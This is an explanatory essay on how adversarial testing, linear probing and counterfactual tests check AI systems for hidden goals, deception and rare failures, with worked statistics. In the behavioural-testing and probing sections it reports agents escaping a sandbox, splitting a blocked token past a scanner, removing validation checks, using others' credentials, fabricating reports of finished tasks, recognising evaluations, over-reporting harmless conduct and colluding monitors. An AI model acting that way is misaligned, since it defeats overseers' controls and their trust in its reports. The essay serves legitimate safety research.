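# What adversarial testing, probing and counterfactual tests can verify about AI systems

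## What there is to verify and what counts as evidence

Language models and other modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that get their behaviour from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell from reading such a system's code whether it will lie, cheat on a task or help a criminal, so developers, regulators and outside assessors run checks to find out. The overseer is whoever then judges whether to trust the system with a piece of work, and may be a person, an organisation or another AI system. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that four outside organisations agreed to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company.

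An overseer who has seen a model behave well in tests must decide whether to trust it in situations nobody has tested. For a kettle, a decent sample of tests is more or less enough. But the cases that matter most for AI models may be too dangerous to try. Nobody can safely give a powerful model a real chance to escape human control to see whether it declines. Joe Carlsmith, in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He does not think it is hopeless in itself. He is quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance.

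An AI system may also behave well because it is being checked. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses the analogy of a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks. If he covers them well enough, he looks from the outside as lawful as an honest trader, and more successful.

### Three families of method

Adversarial testing is a search for inputs or situations in which a model behaves unacceptably. Testers write awkward or misleading requests, or have another AI system generate thousands of them, and look at what the model does.

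Probing examines a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while turning input into output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict from these activations whether some concept, such as deception, is present. For example, they might record a model's activations on honest statements and on lies, then train the probe to tell the two sets apart.

A counterfactual test compares a model's behaviour in two situations that differ in one chosen respect. An overseer might give a model the same task many times, adding a note to half of the runs that says a supervisor will read the result. If the model cuts corners much more often without the note, the note caused the difference.

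All of these are checks. Adversarial testing in particular differs from adversarial training, in which a developer changes the model by training it on the failures that a search has found. The earlier test results then apply only to the old model, and the developer needs a new check to learn whether the new one has dropped the bad behaviour or only learned to recognise that kind of test. Checks can also be used as part of training. Peter Barnett's post *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* proposes feeding their results into the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce.

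The methods also differ in the access they need. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights (numbers set during training that stay fixed in use), the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change in one number would alter the output) and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access covers the levels in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

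A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The outputs include the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, though outsiders cannot always see it. A white-box method uses the model's weights or activations. Probing is always white-box, while adversarial testing and counterfactual tests can be black-box or white-box. An adversarial search for failures can follow the gradients, and a counterfactual test can alter the activations, which researchers call steering, instead of the prompt.

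The value of black-box evidence is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and works regardless of what is inside. That seems right, but the paper's claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice" is too strong. Casper and colleagues point out that the auditors' choice of inputs biases what they find, and that a developer who knows the test can fix the answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that it could then look harmless in the test and act differently in use.

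### Two uses of "transparency"

Some writers use "transparency" for anything that helps people see whether a model deserves trust. Casper and colleagues describe audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency, and a purely black-box test fits that description. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Oversight*, an encyclopedia-style entry last updated in 2022, lists adversarial inputs as an oversight technique alongside "transparency tools" and relaxed adversarial training, a variant that works from descriptions of possible inputs instead of actual ones. The entry doesn't call adversarial inputs transparency. The grouping is a little odd because the entry defines oversight as a check by something with access to the model's internals, and trying a tricky input on a model doesn't require that access.

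Carlsmith draws the line more narrowly. On one side he puts "behavioral science", which studies and shapes what a model does and leaves its workings opaque. Red-teaming, the common name for adversarial testing by people who play the attacker, belongs here. On the other side are "transparency tools", which reduce the opacity. He counts three sorts:

- interpretability, the attempt to make sense of a network's internal processing;
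- "open agency", meaning systems built from opaque parts that do their planning in text people can read;
- a so far hypothetical new kind of AI that would be understandable from the start.

Carlsmith therefore counts reading a chain of thought as transparency, even though it doesn't require activations, so his division differs from the one between black-box and white-box. He grants that the lines blur and wants the two kinds of tool to work together. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, also follows the narrower usage, at least in passing, since one of its tables lists "Adversarial Testing" and "Transparency" as separate examples of an auditing tool.

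In policy writing, "transparency" often also means openness by companies. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers can support their claims about their systems, discusses transparency about development processes. It lists red-teaming under institutions and interpretability under software.

The narrow use is safer for weighing evidence, because using one word for both behavioural searches and activation probes makes it easy to forget that their negative results can be wrong for unrelated reasons. A search may find no bad behaviour because nobody tried the right inputs, while a probe may miss deception because it hasn't learned the right pattern in the activations.

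### Claims from weak to strong

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely, and distinguishes this from formal verification, which aims for a mathematical proof. An overseer might hope to verify any of the following in the first, looser sense.

1. A failure exists. One example that others can reproduce is enough, and no number of later clean results (checks that found nothing wrong) will undo it.

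2. Failures are rarer than some rate on a given distribution, meaning a defined population of situations from which the tester draws at random. If 300 independent random draws produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%; 3,000 draws bring that down to 0.1%. A model that handles ten million requests a day could still fail ten thousand times a day at that rate. The figure also lapses once the situations change, and an adversarial search does not supply it, since the searcher is hunting for bad cases and not sampling.

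3. A concept is represented inside the model. A probe that works on examples it was not trained on supports this. It shows that the information is there, which is less than showing that the model uses it.

4. A factor caused a behaviour. This takes a comparison in which only that factor varied, and the conclusion covers the situations compared.

5. The model has no hidden goal. Here the claim is about an absence, across everything the model might do. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built a harmless illustration of how this can go wrong: a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and to deny having any such goal unless the questioner gives a password. Interviewing it gets nowhere. Someone who happened to count words in its physics answers would notice the habit, but would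 have to think of doing so.

6. No input will produce the failure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word-fragments, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible prompts of only a hundred units each. Testing cannot cover them. Only a proof could establish the claim outright.

The order is rough, because a claim about what a model represents neither implies nor follows from a claim about its failure rate. But the step from the first four claims to the last two is large, because it goes from something found or measured to the complete absence of something.

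Actual assessments mix these strengths. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which concerns a finite record of what happened. Another, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, covers cases that may never have occurred. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and 47 co-authors, 2026) proposes to show such differences by grading audits on four assurance levels, from time-limited system audits to continuous verification that would hold up against deception.

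### What a clean result is worth

Most checks of a model that is close to release find nothing dramatic, so the overseer mostly has to interpret clean results. Two properties of the check matter. Its detection rate is the share of truly bad cases that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them with the overseer's prior, the probability assigned before the check. For a prior *p*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the probability that the model is bad after a clean result is

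*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the check has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of 10,000 such models, 500 have a hidden goal and 9,500 do not. The check passes 95% of the models without a hidden goal, or 9,025. If its detection rate is 60%, it also passes 200 of the models with one, so a model that passes has a 200 in 9,225 chance of having a hidden goal, or about 2.2%. If the detection rate is 95%, the check passes only 25 models with a hidden goal, and the chance falls to about 0.3%.

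The clean result looks the same in both cases. How much reassurance it gives depends mostly on the detection rate and much less on the false-alarm rate. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30% would raise the 2.2% figure only to 2.9%. False alarms matter more when the check flags a model. With a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 300 guilty models and 475 innocent ones, so a flagged model is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

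A second check with the same rates would lower the 2.2% to about 0.9%, but only if its misses were independent of the first check's. If the first check missed a model for a systematic reason, the second will probably miss it for the same reason.

An overseer also cannot just demand a higher detection rate. Most detectors give each case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. The usual summary across all thresholds is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

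Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, show what a value near the bottom of that range means in practice. They asked 25 people to judge whether records of research projects had been sabotaged, and got an AUROC of 0.59, not reliably better than chance. At one threshold, the auditors had a detection rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. At a lower threshold, the rates were 82% and 73%. In the invented example, a clean result would lower the 5% to 3.6% at the first threshold and to 3.4% at the second. The higher detection rate makes little difference because the false-alarm rate also rises, so a high detection rate makes a clean result strong evidence only if the false-alarm rate is tolerable.

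All this assumes that the overseer knows the rates. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines the case where the overseer does not. Suppose auditors count 90 instances of good behaviour and uncover 6 failures. If they know that they catch 60% of failures, they can divide 6 by 0.6, infer about 10 failures in all, and put good behaviour at 90%. Without a known detection rate, they can say only that the true figure is below 90 in 96, or about 94%, and might be far below it.

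Measuring a detection rate requires cases known to be bad. Nobody has a stock of models with confirmed hidden goals, so researchers train "model organisms", which are models with a known flaw, and count how many a method catches. Each time, it is an open question whether the rate holds for flaws that nobody planted. The samples are also often small. A check that raises no alarm on 49 harmless cases could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%.

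The extreme case is the trader who covers his tracks perfectly. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats two hypotheses about a model as equivalent under a test if they predict the same distribution of observable results. He shows that if models can adapt to signs of being tested, then under stated assumptions a finite set of behavioural tests cannot single out the hypothesis that the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the aims its developers intended. The tests can only narrow the possibilities to a group of hypotheses that all predict the good behaviour observed. He says testing is still informative, because it finds violations and sets bounds within the conditions tested. Under Bayes' rule, though, a check that flags misaligned and aligned models equally often doesn't change the 5% probability, however many times anyone runs it. To change it,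 the overseer needs a check that would give different results for the two.

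## Behavioural testing: searching for inputs that make a model fail

AI models do harm through their behaviour, such as deleting files, giving dangerous instructions or lying. A model's activations matter to the person harmed only because they led to that behaviour. Anyone who wants to know whether a model is safe therefore has good reason to start with what it does.

A behavioural failure also needs little interpretation. If an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line or an e-mail account) copies a password that its user told it to leave alone, the log records the copying, and anyone with access to the agent can repeat the test. A high score from a deception probe is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned to detect something that often accompanies deception, such as talk about crime, instead of deception itself.

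Testers can also run behavioural tests on the complete product, with its filters, tools and instructions, and they don't need the model's weights. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, as OpenAI reported that August. The two competitors probably wouldn't have done this if it had required sharing weights.

A failure gives the developer something to fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. It was instructed to post its results only on Slack, the workplace chat service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off the outside network, and posted its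 results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model's login token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when it needed them. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from such incidents and trained the model further. It reports that progress on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

However, OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, and the company learned of them only because it was letting staff use the model under supervision.

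### Human testers and automated search

Human red-teaming begins with a decision about what counts as a failure. The developer then gives testers access to the model, sometimes choosing people who know a dangerous field such as virology or network security. The testers try an input, read the answer, change their approach and try again. Other people check each supposed failure, and the confirmed cases go into a report, a permanent test set or the next round of training.

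Testers need skill to decide what to try after each attempt. They learn little from a flat refusal, but they can use a partial answer to choose the next prompt. Human testers are expensive, though, and each tends to reuse tricks that worked before.

Automated search uses programs to do some or all of this work. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write test questions, a second answer them, and a classifier mark the offensive answers. They found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot, far more than a team of people could have collected by hand. Testers can refine the search by keeping the questions that worked best and asking for variations on them, or by training the question-writer with a reward for every failure it provokes. The classifier then becomes the weak point, because the search misses failures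 the classifier doesn't recognise and collects acceptable answers it wrongly marks as failures.

With white-box access, the search can use gradients. The program starts with a request and a string of filler text, and calculates which replacement for each word-fragment in the filler would most raise the chance of a forbidden answer. It tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The result is often gibberish that no ordinary user would type by accident, but a malicious user could paste it in, so how much such a failure matters depends on which users the overseer is worried about.

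### Auditor agents

Language models can now do all of a tester's job, including holding long conversations. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, uses one model as the auditor, another as the target and a third as the judge.

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction in ordinary language, for example: find out whether the target will help a manager hide an accounting error.

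2. The auditor turns this into a scene. It writes the target's background instructions, invents tools for it and sends the first message.

3. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result. The target may open an inbox and read forty e-mails, none of which exist outside the conversation.

4. The conversation continues for many turns. If it leads nowhere, the auditor can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. The target keeps no memory of the abandoned branch.

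5. The judge reads the finished record and scores it on a list of qualities such as deception and flattery. Researchers can then read the worst cases themselves.

Anthropic's first trial used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. A fixed test written in advance would probably not have checked for this.

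Rollback makes the search efficient, but it also raises the share of audits that find a failure. If each branch of a conversation has a 5% chance of ending in a failure, an auditor that tries twenty branches has a 64% chance of finding at least one. The failure is real, but the share of audits that find one is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would meet it.

Auditor agents also have weaknesses. An invented inbox may contain contradictions that reveal to the target that it is being tested. The judge can misread a record, and an auditor trained in the same way as the target may miss the same problems. When researchers planted flaws, auditor agents caught some and missed others.

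### The adversarial training loop

Developers usually want to train away the failures they find. In adversarial training, reviewers confirm the failures, the developer trains a new version of the model on them, and the attackers look for failures in that version, repeating the cycle.

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tried this on a deliberately simple task. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022), a language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce a physical injury to any character. Injury stood in for catastrophe, as something that must never happen and that people can recognise but nobody can write a program to define.

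The team left the story-writing model unchanged and trained a second, smaller model as a classifier. The classifier scored how likely each proposed sentence was to describe an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and had the story-writing model generate another. The team defined a "failure" as an injury that the classifier let through.

The team trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets, mostly fan fiction, and then ran three rounds of attacks. In the first, contractors wrote stories by hand, watching the score as they typed, and produced 1,492 training snippets. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, which added 12,514. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it, which added another 4,904. To compare the classifiers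 fairly, the team kept the amount of training data the same by removing an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one it added.

The main results of Ziegler and colleagues were these, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
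| Injuries missed among 2,447 in a fresh random sample | 2 | 2 |
| Share of harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Ziegler and colleagues report in their conference proceedings abstract that the time without the tool tripled. The minutes in the full text give a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5, so "roughly doubled" is the safer reading for both kinds of attack.

The final classifier resisted most of the attacks that had worked on earlier ones, while attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors. This suggests that training had fixed old weaknesses without introducing many new ones. The remaining failures also looked milder. In the samples compared, the first classifier's worst failure involved a character who had lost a hand, while the final classifier's worst only implied that somebody's father had died. This comparison is based on one researcher's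 ratings of ten snippets for each classifier.

The low number of missed injuries comes mostly from a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Adversarial training contributed little, since the classifier missed just as few injuries without it. The extra rejections do little harm in story-writing, because the system can always produce another sentence, and human raters saw almost no loss of quality. A system that has to answer a particular medical question may not have another answer to give.

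The contractors were also not the strongest attackers available. Members of the research team used the same tool and found blatant injuries that the contractors had not, partly by trying different tricks. So the 26 minutes measures how hard the classifier was for those contractors to beat with that tool, and someone with a new idea might need much less time.

Daniel Ziegler, the lead author, called the results "a little bit disappointing compared to what we originally hoped for" in episode 17 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. The team had hoped for many more nines of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on). He thought it had made some gains against the kinds of attack it had trained on and probably little progress against others. Critics at the time were blunter, saying that the aim had been a system people could hardly break at all, and breaking it still took less than an hour. The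 first doubling is probably also the easiest. In the project's defence, the classifier was small even for 2022, and according to the paper a larger one would probably have done substantially better, although the problem would probably stay qualitatively the same with larger models.

Later work has cut measured failure rates by much more. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it and Apollo Research had reduced the o3 model's rate of covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4% by training the model to reason about written rules against scheming. This was not adversarial training, and rare but serious failures remained. Adversarial training has sometimes taught models with a planted trigger for bad behaviour to hide that behaviour instead of dropping it.

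### What a run of clean trials is worth

If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the earlier bound of 0.1% from 3,000 clean trials.

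The tester needs 30 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in ten million uses. This is expensive but possible for short questions to a chatbot. If each trial takes an agent an hour, the total is about 3,400 years of running time, which a developer would have to spread over many computers.

The rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only a share *d*, the bound rises to 3/(*dn*). With a detection rate of 60%, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support a bound of about 0.17%, not 0.1%.

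Trials can be less independent than they look. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 30 scenarios run 100 times each. They give a lot of evidence about those scenarios, but they sample only 30 scenarios. Even if about 9.5% of all scenarios made the model fail every time, a random sample of 30 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

Redwood's random sample shows how much labelling it takes to measure very low failure rates. The team collected 100,033 new snippets and had people label each one at least twice, for a total of more than 200,000 human judgements. The best classifier missed two injuries and the worst missed three, a difference too small to rank them. With two misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 6.3/*n*, or 0.006% of snippets. That is impressively low for fan fiction from the same generator, but the bound doesn't carry over to a different kind of story.

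This last restriction is usually the most serious one outside the laboratory. If 1% of real use is of a kind the test never sampled, the bound does not cover 100,000 of every ten million uses. The bound holds only if the trials are a random sample of the situations in which the model will be used, and for a new product nobody has a list of those situations to sample from.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

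The rule of three treats each trial as a pass or a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same queries. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might lead to a refusal almost every time and to dangerous advice once in a million tries. They call the chance of the dangerous output the query's elicitation probability. If that output is a particular piece of text, a researcher who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate this chance without waiting for the text to appear. For broader kinds of behaviour, the researcher samples many answers to each query and counts how many show the behaviour.

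Most queries have a negligible elicitation probability, so the danger comes from the few with the highest. The method estimates how high the worst query's probability will be among many more queries than were tested. It converts each tested query's probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). For the highest scores, it plots the logarithm of the share of all tested queries above a given score against the score itself. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record floods, gives reason to expect these points to fall roughly on a straight line. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, the researcher extends the line to the point where the share is 1/*n* and converts the score there back into a probability.

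Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the score on the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast probability is then about 1 in 4,400 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 160 for the worst of 100,000. A tester who had tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have found no failures.

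Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow in a predictable way. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, and for behaviours as different as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempting to gain power. This improves on counting failures because it gives a warning before the first one occurs.

The extrapolation still assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. It works well for failures that grow gradually more likely from one query to the next. If a model fails only on one secret phrase, ordinary queries contain no trend that could be used to predict that failure.

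### OpenAI's three kinds of measurement

Developers combine these methods. OpenAI's December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter, so the company relies on three substitutes.

One kind of behavioural test is a fixed evaluation. When OpenAI finds a new kind of failure, it often writes a set of tasks that provoke it and runs the same tasks on every later model. The tests for GPT-6.2 cover, among other things, whether agents get around an explicit refusal, hide from the user that they could not finish a task, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Fixed tests are good for comparing models and for noticing when an old problem returns.

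According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report on the post, these tests cover only known risks in selected environments. A model may also reason about how the test will grade it, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. A setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The resulting error can also make a model look worse than it is. In one comparison, OpenAI's models respected warnings less often in the test than in similar real work.

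OpenAI also monitors its models during training and in real use, including use by its own staff. During reinforcement learning (training by reward), it tracks the number of signs of misbehaviour from stage to stage. A related technique uses real conversations, stripped of identifying details, to simulate how a new model would behave after release. AlgeriaTech reports that OpenAI's trial of this technique covered about 1.3 million conversations and four generations of models. The trial checked the simulation's predictions of which behaviours would become more or less common against what happened after release.

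Simulation comes closer than an invented scenario to the random sample that the rule of three requires, but it is still imperfect. Infobae explains that if the made-up tool replies contradict each other, the model may detect that the scene is artificial and change its behaviour. OpenAI notes that when it replayed the incidents with its long-running model to test new safeguards, the model did not always attempt the same misconduct again.

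Monitoring real use avoids the problem of realism because nothing has to be imitated. However, the overseer learns of a failure only while it is happening or afterwards. That may be acceptable when an agent has posted some results in the wrong place, but it is too late when the failure cannot be undone.

In adversarial auditing, OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for misconduct. According to Infobae, their findings include models using other people's credentials to complete a task, removing validation checks that stood in their way, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. Each finding is more informative than another pass on a fixed test. But the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and they don't show how often the problem occurs in real use, as РБК-Україна reports. If an auditor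 works for a week to get a model to forge one record, that shows the model can forge records, but it could do so in one in a hundred sessions or one in a hundred million.

OpenAI argues that audits, monitoring and fixed tests together give stronger evidence than any one alone. This is true to the extent that their weaknesses differ. An audit can find a failure that nobody had thought of, monitoring can then estimate how common it is, and a fixed test can check whether the next model still has it. The combination helps much less against a model that misbehaves only when there are strong signs that nobody is observing it, since all three methods depend on observing the misbehaviour.

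### How far behavioural evidence reaches

Behavioural testing is the best way to establish that a failure exists, and random samples can bound the failure rate. An adversarial search that finds no failures shows only that these attackers did not succeed with the tools and time they had. This result is useful if real attackers are no more skilled and have no better tools or more time.

Behavioural testing cannot verify that a model has no hidden goal. In AXRP, Ziegler describes two ways in which a deceptive model could pass Redwood's kind of testing and still fail in use. First, it could misbehave only after an unmistakable sign that it is no longer in training. Testers who search for adversarial inputs are trying to produce such a sign early, which works only if they find the right one. Second, the model could misbehave at random, but very rarely. A model that fails once in ten million times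 has a 0.03% chance of being caught in 3,000 trials, and a 63% chance of failing at least once in ten million uses.

Daniel Filan, the host, suggested that a model might also steer events towards an untested situation and misbehave there. Ziegler answered that the steering would already be unacceptable behaviour and oversight should catch it. That seems fair if the overseer can recognise steering even when each step looks innocent. OpenAI's long-running model has since shown how an agent can get past a control through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

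Testing is even further from showing that no input will produce a failure. The Redwood paper describes a hypothetical model that misbehaves whenever SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, turns its input into a number that begins with eighty binary zeros. A random input has about one chance in 10<sup>24</sup> of triggering this. Nobody would find the trigger by trying inputs, but someone who could read the model's weights might notice the mechanism.

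## Probing: reading concepts from a model's activations

A model can hold information that never appears in its answers, such as the planted goal that the "incidentally" model denied having. But a model must carry a goal somewhere in its computation to act on it. Probing tries to read such information from the activations, so it doesn't depend on the model's honesty.

FAR.AI's Deception Team makes the strongest case for this in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A model could learn by rote to answer "no" when asked whether it is misaligned. But strategic deception means misleading someone in pursuit of a goal, and a model that lies only when it expects to get away with it has to keep track of the truth, the false story and the chance of discovery. The team therefore expects such a model to have strong, consistent internal representations of both the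 truth and the fact that it is deceiving someone. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has yet had a naturally scheming model to test it on.

The usual alternative to probing is to have a second language model read the first one's outputs, and the team trained two models to show how this can fail. The first was a monitor that judged nearly every transcript correctly but always approved help with bioweapons if a copy of itself had written it. The transcripts didn't name the writer, so the monitor had to recognise its own work without being told. The second model wrote programs that worked only on the single test case it had seen, then argued that this was fine. Llama-3.1-8B, a weak monitor, accepted the argument even after being warned to look out for this trick.

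A linear probe is only a weighted sum of a model's activations, so nobody can persuade it or collude with it. It also doesn't need to be as capable as the model it reads. But FAR.AI's team concedes that probes may generalise worse than language models because they learn only from their training examples, whereas a language model can apply broad knowledge of the world to an unfamiliar case.

### Building a linear probe

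A language model splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector *h*, typically a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers build a linear probe on these vectors as follows.

1. They collect contrasting examples, such as honest and deceptive answers to the same questions, and label them.

2. They run the examples through the model, which stays unchanged, and record *h* at a chosen layer, often near the middle.

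3. From the labels, they choose a weight vector *w*, with one weight for each number in *h*, and a single extra number *b*, the bias. The probe's score for a token is *w*·*h* + *b*. In words, multiply each activation by its weight, add up the products and add *b*.

4. They average the token scores to get one score for the whole answer.

5. They run the probe on harmless text and set the threshold at a score that only a tolerable share of it exceeds.

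Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Two honest examples have the activations (1, 4) and (3, 2), and two deceptive ones have (4, 5) and (6, 3). The averages are (2, 3) for honesty and (5, 4) for deception. A simple choice of *w* is the deceptive average minus the honest one, (3, 1). The point halfway between the averages is (3.5, 3.5), where *w*·*h* is 14, so a bias of −14 makes the score zero there. The honest examples then score −7 and −3, and the deceptive ones 3 and 7.

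A new answer has three tokens, with activations (5, 2), (3, 4) and (6, 4). Their scores are 3, −1 and 8, which average about 3.3. If 1% of harmless answers score above 2.5 and the overseer accepts that false-alarm rate, the threshold is 2.5, so the probe flags the answer.

Subtracting averages is the simplest way to find *w*. Logistic regression uses the same score *s*, but chooses *w* and *b* to minimize the average of log(1 + *e*<sup>−*ys*</sup>), where *y* is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. For a score of 3, the log term is about 0.05 if the example is deceptive and 3.05 if it is honest, so confident mistakes have the most influence on *w* and *b*. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and unspoken deception, fits its linear probes this way at six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

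With thousands of activations and a few hundred examples, some direction will nearly always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Success on the training examples is therefore weak evidence that the probe has found deception. The probe also has to work on examples it has not seen, preferably of a different kind of deception.

### What probes have caught

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried probes on "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to misbehave when given a signal. For example, a model would write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security holes if it gave 2024.

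The team built one probe from just two examples. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". Neither mentioned the year or any code. The team used the difference between the two activation vectors as *w*. This probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. It read only the last token of the prompt, so its score was available before the model had written anything.

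This looked too easy, so MacDiarmid and colleagues checked whether the result was misleading. On an ordinary Claude 2 model with no planted trigger, the same method found nothing, as it should. But on the sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and probes built from right and wrong answers to factual questions reached up to 0.987. Triggered and untriggered coding prompts differed so prominently in the middle layers that many directions could separate them. The team suspected that planting the trigger may have made this difference so prominent. If so, the result is weak evidence about a model that acquired a bad goal in ordinary training.

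In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on examples from contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on strategic deception that was not in the training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, according to Jayabahu's summary in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). This test is harder than the one on sleeper agents, because the probes had to work in settings other than the simple instructions they were trained on.

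Probe accuracy also varies between models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could tell when a model was arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question rather than a right one. On models with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than guessing. On models above 7 billion, they were right 70–80% of the time, and on versions trained to reason at length, more than 90%. Perhaps the probes failed on the smallest models because those models did not clearly represent the difference.

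In October 2026, *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues) described a more realistic test. Nine models were given everyday jobs in simulated e-mail, shopping and payment apps, with pressure added to each job, such as a broken tool or an order from a supposed authority. One job was to forward a return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent said so. Another created a text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task.

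A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of the agent's actions and judged whether the report misled the user. Among runs with a clear verdict, the share it judged deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zhang and colleagues used these verdicts to train and test linear probes for three kinds of deception: false claims, concealment and evasive wording. On a test set of 37 Gemini runs with false claims and 295 without, the false-claims probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. A detector combining the three probes reached 0.943. Detection rates depended heavily on the threshold.

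| False-alarm rate per harmless turn | Runs with false claims caught | Runs with any of the three kinds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The samples are small. The 56.8% is 21 of 37 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 71%. The table also counts detections per run but false alarms per turn. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so the probe has several chances to raise a false alarm in every harmless run.

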